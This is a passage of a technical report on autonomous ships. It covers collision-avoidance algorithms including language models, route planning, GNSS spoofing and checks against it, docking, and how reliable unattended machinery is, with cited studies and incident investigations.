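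The circles in the team's examples covered about 30% more area than the shoals, or about 24% more with a finer grid. In a narrow channel, the circles could cover the only way through, and the software would then command a stop. A large ship needs a long distance to stop, and it may still be in the target's path once it has stopped.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control uses a model of the ship to simulate many manoeuvres over the coming seconds or minutes. It scores each one, carries out the first part of the best manoeuvre and then repeats the process. The inputs are the tracks, the planned route and the ship model, and the output is a course and speed or, on some vessels, direct commands to the thrusters.

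Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro published a prominent collision-avoidance method for ships in 2016. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven terms that the method adds up to score each candidate manoeuvre. One is the risk of collision. Two cover COLREG compliance and transitions, two penalise departures from the autopilot's planned speed and course, and two penalise changes of speed and course from one step to the next. Each candidate is a constant change to the planned course and speed. The ship follows the manoeuvre with the lowest score for five seconds, and then the software recalculates.

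In the crossing example, holding course would score badly on collision risk, and turning to port would score badly on COLREG compliance. The choice between turning to starboard and slowing down would then depend on how heavily the designer has weighted changes of course against changes of speed. COLREG does not specify these weights, and poorly chosen ones could let the software break a rule to save a little time. Jose and colleagues expect people to keep supervising such systems for the foreseeable future. In their set-up, an operator either approves the proposed manoeuvre or takes control.

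Predicting what the other vessel will do is also difficult. Many motion planners assume that it will hold its course. If both vessels run such a planner, each tries to resolve the encounter alone, and their manoeuvres can clash. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets each vessel plan for both. It assumes that the other vessel is also trying to reach a goal, avoid a collision and follow the rules. It considers 1,000 combinations of thruster commands that the two vessels could use over the next ten seconds, and penalises a collision 10 to 20 times as heavily as a broken rule. It then averages the combinations, giving the best-scoring ones the most weight, and carries out its own vessel's part of the result.

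The team compared planners in simulated Amsterdam canals. The table shows how many runs ended without a collision or a deadlock (vessels blocking each other).

| Planner | Two vessels head-on | Two vessels crossing | Four vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for all vessels, without knowing the others' goals | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 60 |
| Same planner, assuming others hold course | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 42 of 60 |
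| Earlier optimisation-based planner | 52 of 100 | 74 of 100 | Not tested |

The version that assumed others would hold course made both vessels turn left in a quarter of the head-on runs, although the rules require them to turn right. Most of the earlier planner's failures were deadlocks. Its smooth penalty for breaking rules pushed the vessels apart, and the canal left them little room. The interaction-aware planner completed all 780 of its runs, including those of two variants that had more information.

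Trevisan and colleagues then tested the planner on two real boats, each 0.9 metres long, on an outdoor lake at TU Delft. The boats completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without colliding or breaking a rule. This is good evidence that the method copes with wind, waves and an imperfect model of the boat. However, the boats moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, slower than walking pace, and shared their positions and speeds over wifi, so the trial did not test a lookout. Both boats also ran the same software. Twenty successes are compatible with a true failure rate above one in ten. A planner for a ship would also need to cover much more than the next ten seconds, and the calculation is already too slow with more vessels, taking 81 milliseconds for two and 212 for five against a limit of 100.

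### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns manoeuvres through trial and error in a simulator, adjusting itself to earn a higher numerical reward. The designer specifies what to reward but does not program the manoeuvres.

Networks trained by deep reinforcement learning could already avoid collisions in simple encounters several years ago. The network in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) behaved correctly in all 100 runs of a head-on encounter and all 100 runs of a crossing from each side. The paper gives no guarantee that this would carry over to more complex traffic. A network can also learn behaviour that its designers did not intend. The one in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) normally passed behind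 a crossing ship, but crossed ahead with a good margin when the ship approached from more than 45 degrees.

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried the method in crowded coastal waters. Their network uses recent readings of the ship's motion and nearby hazards, plus an overhead picture drawn from radar, AIS and charts, to choose one of 18 headings. A velocity-obstacle check first rules out any heading that would soon lead to a collision. In simulation, the ship reached its goal in 93% of runs along a coast and 90% of runs into a port, compared with 70% and 67% for a plain velocity-obstacle controller and 83% and 77% for a network rewarded for following COLREG.

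These percentages come from at most a few dozen runs. The reward in *Sim2Sea* has no term for COLREG, so the 93% measures arrival without a collision, not compliance with the rules. A 7 to 10% failure rate would be unacceptable on a working ship, even in waters this crowded.

Cui and colleagues also ran the network on a 17-ton boat at 10 knots, with an operator in the cabin. The coastline and fixed obstacles were simulated, while data on real vessels came through AIS. The full system completed its trials without a collision. A version trained without random currents and sensor noise weaved from side to side. Another version, which had no memory of recent readings, steered erratically and ended in collisions. The velocity-obstacle check did not prevent them because it assumes that the boat moves in straight lines and ignores its momentum.

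### Language models

Designers cannot write a rule or build a simulation for every unusual situation, so since 2025 researchers have tried using language models for some of them. *Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one large model to run the process. This model calls ordinary programs to get sensor readings and calculate the closest point of approach (CPA). It also queries a smaller model trained on 150,000 three-ship scenes with answers checked by captains. The output is a recommended course and speed, with reasons in plain text.

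In simulation, the system handled head-on, crossing, overtaking and three-ship encounters. When the team told it that a large area of fishing nets had appeared to starboard, it dropped its planned starboard turn and recommended slowing or stopping, a response nobody had programmed. It took 15 seconds on average to make a decision, compared with 58 seconds for a DeepSeek model in the same role. In the crossing example, the ships get about 120 metres closer in 15 seconds and 450 metres closer in 58. These distances are tolerable in open water but not in a harbour.

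When the DeepSeek model had to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA) itself, it made errors and took excessive avoiding action. When conventional code supplied the figures, it passed both targets safely. Conventional code should therefore do this arithmetic. Ma and colleagues reported individual runs but no failure rate. In one head-on run, the ships passed 0.16 nautical miles (about 300 metres) apart, roughly the length of the simulated tanker.

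In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) gave a narrower task to models that combine images with language. When something strange appears, the model chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre to keep the vessel safe until a remote operator takes over. It can only hold position or pick a track that other software has checked. The team used 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or an unusual sign, and asked at least 11 people which choices were acceptable. The best model made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes and took about 16 seconds. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the track furthest to starboard in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error for these percentages overlap.

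The models did best on fires and worst on diver's flags, which are small and easy to mistake for a buoy. In five runs on the water, the system chose a track and the operator then took over, but a person had to trigger the alert and the model took about 30 seconds. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate, but they will still miss a flag that is too small in the image.

### Whether COLREG can be turned into code

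A common objection to all these methods is that COLREG depends on human judgement and cannot be coded. Ma and colleagues say conventional programs struggle partly because navigation involves contradictions and uncertainties, and Liu and colleagues list interpreting COLREG as a continuing challenge.

Vague wording is the easiest part of the objection to answer, since designers can choose numbers, though they don't all choose the same ones. COLREG gives no angle for a head-on encounter. Patil and colleagues used 5 degrees either side of the bow and noted that others had used 15, while *Staying on Spec* (2026), on software that monitors compliance, uses 10. Suppose two ships on a collision course at equal speed each see the other 8 degrees off the bow. With a 10-degree limit they are meeting head-on and both turn to starboard, but with a 5-degree limit they are crossing and only the ship with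 the other to starboard has to turn. The difference is fairly harmless here, because that ship turns to starboard either way, and under Rule 14 a vessel in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on. Each designer can therefore settle the angles and distances for two ships in clear weather, but there is no such threshold for good seamanship in general.

With three or more vessels, the rules can conflict. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it while also turning for another crossing from starboard. COLREG puts avoiding a collision above the other duties but does not rank those duties against each other. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this incomplete ranking. Avoiding a collision comes first, giving way and holding course come next with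 neither above the other, and a shorter route can only break ties. The software looks for a set of tracks in which no vessel could do better by changing its own track alone.

No vessels collided in seven simulated encounters, each involving two to four vessels. Some vessels broke rules, but in every case obeying the rule would have meant complying less well with a duty of equal or higher priority. In one encounter, each of three ships had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard, which broke their duty to stand on.

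Lercher and colleagues' method is a strong counterexample to the claim that code cannot deal with conflicting rules, but it is less useful to a ship at sea today. In a version of the three-ship encounter, the legal ranking alone left 102 acceptable sets of tracks, so the ships needed a shared way to choose. They exchange proposed tracks and commit to one set before the encounter begins. The largest case had about 165,000 combinations to check, and Lercher and colleagues do not yet have a real-time version. The experiments also assume good visibility and that all the ships take part. Trevisan's planner does not require ships to exchange plans, and it broke only three rules in 60 runs with four vessels, but it too assumed that the other vessels were running the same software.

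When a give-way vessel breaks the rules, COLREG Rule 17 first allows and then requires the stand-on vessel to act. The difficulty is choosing when. In the worked crossing, the target is the stand-on vessel. If own ship does nothing for ten minutes and the target then turns 30 degrees to starboard, CPA rises to only 0.40 miles, about half of what the same turn by own ship would achieve. In one of Ma's simulations, the system held its course for a ship crossing from port, determined after about six minutes that the other ship would not give way, and turned to starboard. Stopping is another option, though it suits a canal boat better than a tanker. Trevisan's team reports that in earlier work its planner stopped for a human-piloted boat that ignored the rules, and went on once the boat had passed.

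Lercher and colleagues tested whether an auditor could identify a rule-breaker from public information, and their method did so in three of four cases. In the fourth, the suspect was the stand-on vessel throughout and was entitled to go straight ahead. Such a check could help an investigator afterwards, but it does not help the other ships avoid a collision. In both Ma's and Lercher's tests, the offending vessel kept a straight course, which is the easiest misbehaviour to predict. A vessel that turns the wrong way at the last moment leaves other ships much less time to respond.

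The objection is strongest for agreements made by radio. Two officers may agree to pass starboard to starboard when the rules call for port to port. None of the planners described here takes such an agreement as an input. In one run, Navigation-GPT advised "close communication" with a target, but it has no radio among its tools. Exchanging tracks, as in Lercher's method, could replace radio agreements between equipped ships, but not with an ordinary trawler that lacks the equipment. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator study in which Hodne and colleagues tested software that held radio conversations. People trusted the software less than a human officer, and Hodne and colleagues recommended continued oversight from a remote operations centre.

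For now, an officer or remote operator has to make these agreements and relay them to the software. In a velocity-obstacle planner, that could be as simple as setting the side on which to pass the target.

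## Planning a route, following it and berthing

The avoiding manoeuvres described above all start from a planned route and return to it. Planning that route, following it and berthing are separate functions that allow very different amounts of time for a decision.

| Function | Time to act | Output | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage planning | Hours to days | Waypoints and speeds | Routine as advice; the master approves the plan |
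| Track-keeping | Seconds to minutes | Rudder commands | Routine on crewed ships |
| Holding position | Seconds | Thruster commands | Routine on offshore vessels |
| Berthing | Seconds, within metres | Thruster commands, then mooring | A few ships on fixed routes, usually with crew aboard |

### Finding the cheapest route

Weather-routing software divides the sea into a grid and estimates the cost of crossing each cell. Most of the cost is fuel, which depends on distance, speed, wind, waves and current. The software can add a charge for arriving late. If c(i, j) is the cost of moving from cell i to its neighbour j, the lowest cost of reaching j is

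C(j) = the smallest value of C(i) + c(i, j) among the neighbours i

The software works outwards from the departure port until it has a value for the destination, then traces back the path with the lowest value. Forecast conditions in a cell change with time, for example as a storm passes, so the software needs a separate value for each cell at each hour.

A ship's arrival time affects how much fuel it uses. Fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of speed, so slowing from 12 knots to 11 saves about 16%. If the berth will not be free until the evening, the ship should slow down to arrive then.

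Suppose a ship draws 9 metres and its owner requires at least 2 metres of water under the keel, so it needs a depth of 11 metres. It has to cross this grid from west to east, starting and finishing in the middle row. Each cell shows the fuel needed and the shallowest depth, and every change of row uses one more tonne of fuel.

| Row | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 t, 40 m | 7 t, 35 m | 6 t, 40 m |
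| Middle | 5 t, 30 m | 4 t, 10 m | 5 t, 30 m |
| South | 6 t, 50 m | 9 t, 50 m | 7 t, 50 m |

The route that burns the least fuel, 14 tonnes, runs straight through the middle, but it crosses a bank with only one metre of water under the keel. If the software excludes that cell, the best route goes north of the bank and burns 5 + 1 + 7 + 1 + 5 = 19 tonnes. Passing to the south would burn 21 tonnes because of rough seas.

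Safety limits on depth or wave height have to exclude cells outright. If a designer instead added a penalty for shallow water, say three tonnes of fuel for each missing metre of clearance, the route over the bank would total 17 tonnes and the planner would still choose it. The depth used for each cell must also be its shallowest, since an average could hide a rock.

### Staying on the line

Track-keeping software measures how far the ship is to the right of the line between two waypoints. This distance is the cross-track error, e. To get back, the software aims at a point on the line a fixed distance Δ ahead:

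desired heading = course of the line − arctan(e / Δ)

It then sets the rudder, with positive angles to starboard:

rudder angle = K₁ × (desired heading − actual heading) − K₂ × rate of turn

The designer tunes K₁ and K₂ to the ship. If a ship is heading due north along a northward line but is 100 metres to the right of it, and Δ is 600 metres, the desired heading is 9.5 degrees left of north. With K₁ at 1, the rudder first moves 9.5 degrees to port. With K₂ at 20 seconds, the rudder is almost back to the centre by the time the ship has swung 5 degrees and is turning left at 0.2 degrees a second. Without the K₂ term, the ship would overshoot and weave across the line.

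Currents need a further correction. If this ship is moving at 12 knots, a one-knot current from the west would push it about 50 metres to the right of its line. It would stay there, because the 4.8-degree change in heading at that distance is only enough to cancel the drift. Controllers therefore add a third term, which builds up for as long as the error lasts.

Ships have used such controllers for decades. The controllers work less well at low speed, when little water flows past the rudder. This is one reason berthing needs different equipment.

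### Keeping enough water under the keel

A controller will follow a planned route accurately even if the route crosses a sandbank. In 2016 the bulk carrier Muros ran aground on a charted sandbank off eastern England while following the route planned on its electronic chart. British investigators found that the crew had "overlooked, disabled or ignored" the chart system's safeguards, gCaptain (2017) reported.

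That system, the electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), checks for shallow water along the route during planning and again ahead of the moving ship. The navigator sets a safety contour, the depth line that the ship should not cross. The choice depends on the under-keel clearance:

clearance = charted depth + tide − draught − squat

Squat is how much lower a ship sinks in the water because it is moving. A rule of thumb for open water estimates squat in metres as the hull's fullness (the fraction it fills of the box around its underwater part) times the square of the speed in knots, divided by 100. By this rule, a hull with a fullness of 0.7 squats about 1 metre at 12 knots and 0.25 metres at 6 knots.

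The bulk carrier MESHKA ran aground on 31 May 2025 in the Sound, the strait between Sweden and Denmark. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, in *MESHKA* (2026), blamed inadequate voyage planning. The planned route went straight over a shoal, and one check after another failed:

- The ECDIS held only a small-scale chart of the strait, without buoys or detailed depths. Under international rules it has to warn of a complete gap in its charts, but not of a missing detailed chart.
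- The second officer checked the route in a table that could show only 51 legs. The route had 92, and the ship grounded on leg 55.
- The master saw that some legs crossed the safety contour, but assumed that the automatic check would have caught any danger.
- The voyage plan gave a clearance of 1.87 metres for that leg, a wrong figure that someone had typed in by hand.
- The echo sounder measured depth at the bow, where the ship drew 5 metres, though the stern drew 7.21. Nobody had adjusted its alarm for the difference.
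- The ECDIS did sound an alarm near the ten-metre contour, and the bridge team acknowledged it without acting.

The ship was heading south but passed a traffic buoy on the side meant for northbound ships. The shore traffic service did not call until sixteen minutes later, when the ship was already in shallow water.

Software that rejected every route across the ten-metre contour would have kept the MESHKA off the shoal, because even the small-scale chart showed that line. It would also have ruled out the strait for the ship, since the dredged channels further south are only eight metres deep. There the MESHKA would have had 0.79 metres of water under its stern at rest, and squat at 12 knots would have eliminated that clearance. Planning software for such waters needs separate depth and speed limits for each leg. It should also reject routes through any area for which it has no detailed chart.

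### When the position is false

All these safeguards depend on the satellite receiver giving the right position. Suppose the northbound ship is on its line, but the receiver reports a position 100 metres too far east. The controller steers left until the reported position is on the line, which puts the ship 100 metres west of it. The display then shows no error, and the ECDIS checks for shallow water from the wrong position.

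People cause such errors deliberately by jamming or spoofing. The RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* describes jamming as drowning the satellite signals in noise and spoofing as feeding the receiver false signals. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Faragher, the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explained that jamming helps spoofing by making a receiver lose the true satellites and search again, after which it locks on to the stronger false signals.

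Interference affected more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began, according to the shipping-intelligence firm Windward, cited by Hunt (2026) in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. In June, jamming still affected an average of 970 vessels a day in the Strait of Hormuz, according to an expert at British parliamentary hearings covered in UA.News' *Captains urged to navigate without GPS amid Iran-linked jamming*.

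The best-known casualty is the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the ship seemed to its navigators to have jumped hundreds of miles south. The salvage took more than five weeks. The evidence for spoofing is mostly tracking data, in which the ship's broadcast positions jumped in a way the ship could not have moved. gCaptain also noted that other vessels had reported interference in the area the day before. Tracking data cannot show what the officers were relying on when the ship ran aground. BIMCO, a shipping association, wrote only that a ship had "allegedly" run aground after spoofing.

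The Navigator's *Loss of GPS leads to groundings, disruption and delay* (2025) gives the insurer Gard's account of another Red Sea grounding, in which an unnamed ship lost its GPS signal. The crew switched to the ECDIS's estimated position, which the system calculates from an earlier position, course and speed. Hours later the ship hit a coral reef at 11.3 knots. A separate satellite tracking system showed that it was more than 40 nautical miles from its estimated position. A one-knot current would take 40 hours to produce that error, so the starting position or the speed was probably wrong as well.

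### Checking the satellites against other sensors

A spare GPS receiver protects against some faults. In 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of grounding on the Great Barrier Reef after one of its three GPS units, probably with a faulty antenna, began giving wrong positions. That unit supplied the wrong position to the electronic chart, the radars and the ship's AIS broadcasts, gCaptain reported. Software that compared all three units could have identified the faulty one. However, spoofing can mislead all three in the same way, so a ship also needs checks that do not use satellites.

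| Check | What the software compares | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Successive positions with the speed the ship can reach | The false position drifts slowly |
| Radar | Distance and bearing of the coast with the chart | No recognisable coast or fixed mark is in range |
| Depth | Echo-sounder readings with charted depths | The seabed is flat, or the chart or sounder settings are wrong |
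| Inertial | Satellite position with one calculated from measured acceleration and rotation | Too much time has passed since the last reliable position |

The speed check is the easiest. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an interference event off Los Angeles in January 2026 in which one container ship's reported speed rose above 100 knots. Any program could reject that figure. But a false position that drifts from the true one at half a knot would be two nautical miles off after four hours without implying an impossible speed.

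Near land, radar can reveal a slow drift in the satellite position. If the satellite position puts a headland 3 nautical miles away and the radar measures 3.6, the two differ by about 1,100 metres. If the radar position is accurate to about 100 metres, software could reasonably raise an alert when the difference reaches 300 metres. It would then miss a spoofer who shifted the satellite position by 200 metres, an error that is harmless in the open sea but could be fatal in a narrow channel.

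Depth is a weaker check, because many places have the same depth. A series of readings over a slope or ridge is more distinctive than a single reading. The sounder also has to be set up correctly, and the one on the MESHKA showed 8.9 metres of water while the ship was aground.

An inertial unit needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. If it misreads acceleration by one ten-thousandth of gravity, the calculated position is about 180 metres out after ten minutes. Better units stay accurate for longer. Interference in the Gulf typically lasted three or four hours at a time, according to figures that Hunt cites from Lloyd's List Intelligence, so a less accurate unit would also need radar or depth readings.

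These checks are useful only if they are independent. Coast FM's *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn* reports the Royal Institute of Navigation's finding that ships' radars, radios and clocks often depend needlessly on satellite signals. A designer should therefore keep the radar's own distances and bearings separate from the satellite position, and take the heading from a gyrocompass.

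Even a good check can only detect that the ship's position is unreliable. Close to shore, a remote operator can work out the position by taking camera bearings of two lighthouses and finding where the bearings cross on the chart. A ship still in port can wait. Gard also described a master who stayed in a Red Sea port for over a week because GPS showed the ship in a desert.

### Holding position and docking

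Dynamic positioning keeps a vessel in one place with thrusters, which are propellers that push sideways or in any direction. The software measures the error in position and heading, calculates the force and turning effect needed to correct it, and divides these among the thrusters. Wind sensors let the software respond to a gust before the vessel has moved.

Suppose wind pushes a ferry sideways with a force of 60 kilonewtons, acting 5 metres ahead of its centre. The ferry has one thruster 20 metres ahead of the centre and another 20 metres behind it. To balance both the push and the turning effect, the forward thruster has to supply 37.5 kilonewtons and the aft one 22.5. If each can deliver 40, the ferry holds still. Wind force rises with the square of wind speed, so a wind 10% stronger would require about 45 from the forward thruster. The bow would swing, even though the thrusters' combined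 capacity would still exceed the wind force. The operational design domain (ODD) of such a system therefore needs a wind limit for each direction, with a margin for gusts.

Offshore vessels routinely hold position this way beside platforms and over subsea equipment. Many of these systems rely on satellite positions, so they are a poor fallback during spoofing. If spoofing shifts the reported position 50 metres east, the thrusters will move the vessel 50 metres west to compensate.

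Automatic docking uses the same controls with a moving target position. The software slows the ship, lines it up with the berth and moves it in until it touches the fenders. Ordinary GPS can be several metres out, so for the last stretch the ship needs lasers, cameras or short-range radar to measure its distance from the quay directly. At a gentle deceleration of 0.02 metres per second squared, the ship needs 100 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but only about 6 metres from 0.5. Impact energy depends on the square of the speed, so touching the fenders at 0.5 metres per second involves 25 times as much energy as touching them at 0.1.

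Holding a ship at its berth conventionally requires people to handle ropes on board and on the quay. Vacuum pads or mechanical arms on the quay can hold the ship instead, and a ferry making a short stop can push against the berth with its thrusters. These methods need a berth with suitable equipment or a suitable shape, so they are more practical for ships that always use the same few berths.

### Yara Birkeland and the Oslofjord ships

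The best-known ship of this kind is Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory at Herøya in Norway to the port of Brevik. It is 80 metres long and has room for 120 standard containers. The 11-nautical-mile trip takes about an hour. In spring 2024 its owner, Yara, counted 175 voyages since the ship entered service two years earlier. The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023.

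At the time of that count, three people were still on board to supervise, which Yara attributed to regulatory issues. The project manager had earlier hoped to run the ship without a crew within two years, by about the end of 2025, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. There seems to have been no public announcement since then that the crew has left.

The status of the electric ship Marit is more certain. Marit and its sister ship, Therese, which is also electric, carry freight across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for the Norwegian grocery group ASKO. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in July 2026 Marit still had two people aboard, who could take control while the ship awaited final approval.

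The 175 voyages cannot be used to calculate a success rate for automatic docking, because people steered many of them. Yara Birkeland had been in service for about a year before its first fully autonomous trip. Operators do not seem to publish how often automatic docking works. Useful data would include the number of attempts, how often the crew took over and how strong the wind was. Until then, the case for docking without a crew is based on demonstrations and the operators' own confidence.

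### What pilots and local knowledge add

Designers can learn the peculiarities of a fixed route. Yara Birkeland sails the same 11 miles two or three times a week, so its designers can survey both berths and record how the ship behaves there in different winds. The MESHKA, by contrast, went wherever there was cargo, and neither the ship nor any of its bridge officers had been through the Sound before.

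Ships in such waters often take a pilot, a mariner with detailed local knowledge who advises the master. Pilotage through the Sound is voluntary, and the MESHKA had no pilot. A pilot would probably have questioned the route at once. The MESHKA passed east of the shoal's buoy, and a manager of the local pilots told the investigators that southbound ships do not normally do so.

Designers can turn some of this knowledge into code. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, quotes the British sailing directions for Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast. Strong winds from between south-west and north-west raise steep, breaking seas there, especially when the tide is going out. Route-planning software could close the area whenever the wind and tide match that description.

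Other knowledge is not recorded in books. Porathe's great-grandfather, who commanded a coastal steamer in the 1930s, knew that in a westerly storm the water was smooth 40 to 50 metres off the cliff at Islandsberg in Sweden, because waves reflected from the rock cancelled the incoming ones. Ordinary weather grids are too coarse to show this smooth strip. A camera or wave sensor might detect it, but few designers would let a ship approach a cliff in a storm to look for it.

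Pilots can be misled too. The Rosco Poplar had a pilot on board when it nearly hit the reef, and neither the pilot nor the crew knew that a GPS unit was giving false positions, according to the ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). A pilot's knowledge is an independent check only if the pilot compares the position on the screen with radar distances, lights and landmarks.

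## Machinery, faults and lost communications

Planning, steering and avoiding collisions all depend on an engine, a rudder and a supply of electricity. On a crewed ship, engineers keep these working, and at night many of them are on call in their bunks.

### The engine room that runs unattended

The periodically unattended engine room was the first large handover of work from people to software at sea. Engineers once watched the machinery around the clock, reading gauges and starting pumps by hand. Sensors and simple control logic now do most of this work.

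Suppose an engine's lubricating oil is normally at a pressure of 4 bar. If the pressure falls to 3 bar, the control system starts a standby pump and sounds an alarm in the duty engineer's cabin. If the pressure keeps falling and reaches 2 bar, the system stops the engine before the bearings seize. Stopping protects the engine but may endanger the ship, such as in a narrow channel. Designers therefore often have the system slow the engine first and let the bridge crew override some shutdowns.

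The rules for unattended engine rooms assume that people can leave the machinery alone for up to 24 hours. In *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Roa, an engineer at the US Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), wrote that standard systems already switch to standby pumps, slow or shut down machinery, transfer fuel and manage power automatically. According to Roa, engineers are still needed to do routine maintenance, find out why an alarm sounded, and reset and restart machinery after a shutdown. They also line up the valves, run the ballast pumps, set off the fire-extinguishing systems and pump out floodwater.

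The automation therefore covers the hours when little goes wrong. When a significant fault occurs, it usually puts the machinery into a safe condition and alerts someone.

### When nobody can repair anything

On a crewless ship, software has to do the engineers' remaining work, or the equipment has to last the whole voyage without that work. The naval missions Roa had in mind last 30 days or more.

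Duplicating equipment protects mainly against independent faults. If a cooling pump has a 5% chance of failing during a voyage, two pumps that fail independently have only a 0.25% chance of both failing. But some faults, such as dirty fuel or a blocked seawater inlet, disable both at once. If such a fault occurs on 1% of voyages, the chance of losing all cooling is about 1.25%, and a third pump would only lower it to about 1%. Separating the systems so that one fault cannot disable them all then helps more than adding another spare. Roa gives the example of arranging the fuel valves so that a leak on one engine does not force the ship to shut down all its engines.

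A fault in a small part can stop an engine. A clogged seawater strainer, for example, can make the engine overheat, and on a crewed ship somebody cleans the strainer. Roa proposed strainers that the control system cleans or switches when it detects a large pressure drop across them.

Condition monitoring aims to detect faults before they stop a machine. The software compares measurements such as vibration, temperature, oil quality and the electrical insulation of motors with limits and past trends, and switches to the standby machine if it predicts a failure. If the prediction is wrong, the ship may shut down a healthy pump and have to rely on its last one.

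The system also has to decide whether the ship can carry on after a failure. Roa suggested borrowing a program from vessels that hold position with thrusters, which calculates whether enough thrust, power and steering would remain if one more component failed. A ship that has lost one of two generators may still be running well but fail this test, in which case it should head for port or stay out of confined waters.

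Electrical faults leave little time to consult anyone. Suppose two 600-kilowatt generators share a load of 900 kilowatts and one trips. The other will overload and trip too, unless the control system sheds at least 300 kilowatts almost immediately. It might disconnect 200 kilowatts of refrigeration and ventilation and cut propulsion by 150, leaving a load of 550 kilowatts. It then starts a standby generator and reconnects the loads one at a time, since many motors starting together could cause another overload. After a complete blackout, it has to start a generator and reconnect the loads with no power on the switchboard to begin with.

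Automatic restarts are riskier than automatic stops. An engineer who resets a tripped engine will usually look for the cause first. Software can check that oil pressure, temperature and valve positions are back within limits, but a sensor may not detect that a pipe is spraying fuel onto a hot surface. Designers therefore need to limit the number of restart attempts and block restarts after some kinds of shutdown.

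In Roa's list, the control system responds to signs of fire by comparing heat, smoke and optical detectors to reduce false alarms. It then stops the fuel pumps and ventilation, closes dampers and doors, and releases water mist. With nobody aboard, the system can seal the space without waiting for a head count, but no one can put out any fire the mist doesn't extinguish, and sealing the only engine room leaves the ship adrift. IMO's MASS Code requires a ship to remain under control or enter a fallback state after a fire in any one compartment directly linked to its control. A fire in any other single compartment should cause neither a loss of control nor a fallback state.

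Responding to flooding means running pumps, closing doors and sometimes shifting ballast. Water used to fight a fire can also flood the ship, so the Code calls for monitoring the ship's stability throughout any firefighting.

### How long machinery has run untouched

In the 2021 defence authorisation act, the US Congress required the Navy to show that the engine systems of large USVs could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without human intervention or maintenance before it could begin formal development of the vessels. A vessel travelling at 10 knots would cover 7,200 nautical miles in that time, enough to cross the Pacific.

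NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones* (2024) states that an engine system could pass the Navy's test only if it showed no fault that would have required any maintenance on a 30-day uncrewed voyage. The first system passed in December 2023. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) reported the sixth and last success.

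These results show that marine diesels can run for a month untouched, which was in doubt, but they are weaker evidence of how often the engines will do so. An engine with only a 50% chance of lasting 30 days could easily pass a single test, and even six straight passes by one model would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 40%. The last test also took place on land in Utah, without the waves and clogged strainers of an ocean crossing. Testing there ran from 19 June to 5 September, much longer than the 30-day run and the 100 hours of pre-testing that NAVSEA described for the first generator. NAVSEA did not explain the extra time, which could have been spent on preparation or could have included failed attempts.

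The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre research trimaran built by the non-profit ProMare with IBM, had problems at sea that test-stand trials miss. It left Plymouth in England for America in June 2021 but turned back after about three days, when a metal coupling between its generator and the exhaust fractured. On its second attempt, in 2022, it diverted to the Azores because of a faulty switch in the generator's electrical system, then to Halifax in Canada because of trouble charging the generator's starter batteries. It reached Massachusetts at the end of June. Each time the cause was a minor component, not the navigation software, and an engineer aboard with the right spare might have fixed it in an afternoon.

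Very small craft can last longer. L3Harris (2024), a defence company, reported that a surfboard-sized vessel made by the start-up Seasats travelled 2,500 miles from San Diego to Pearl Harbor in ten weeks. The trip lasted more than twice as long as the Navy's engine test, but the vessel averaged only about 1.5 miles an hour. A craft that slow needs far less power than a cargo ship, so its record is little evidence of how long large diesel plants can last.

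The US defence research agency DARPA launched Defiant, a 55-metre ship, in 2025. Its designers left out all provision for people on board and aimed for up to a year at sea without maintenance, about twelve times as long as the Navy's test. Only voyages of similar length could confirm that the ship meets this target.

The US government's confidence has grown faster than this record. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that Congress had been concerned, among other things, about how reliable propulsion machinery would be on ocean crossings in the large and medium USV programmes, which the Navy merged in 2025. In 2026, the Navy official Gassler told the Senate Armed Services Committee that industry's technology was mature enough for the Navy to buy vessels in a competitive market instead of funding more prototypes. This judgement about procurement would be more convincing with published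 figures for failures per thousand hours at sea.

### From a fault to a fallback state

Machinery will sometimes fail, so designers have to decide beforehand what the ship will do when that happens. The MASS Code sets out the order of events, and the table shows it for one fault on an imaginary ship with two steering pumps. The ship's operational envelope allows it to sail on one pump in open water but requires both near a port.

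| Stage | What happens on this ship |
|---|---|
| A system leaves its operational design domain (ODD) | One steering pump fails in mid-ocean, and the steering system detects that it no longer meets its design conditions |
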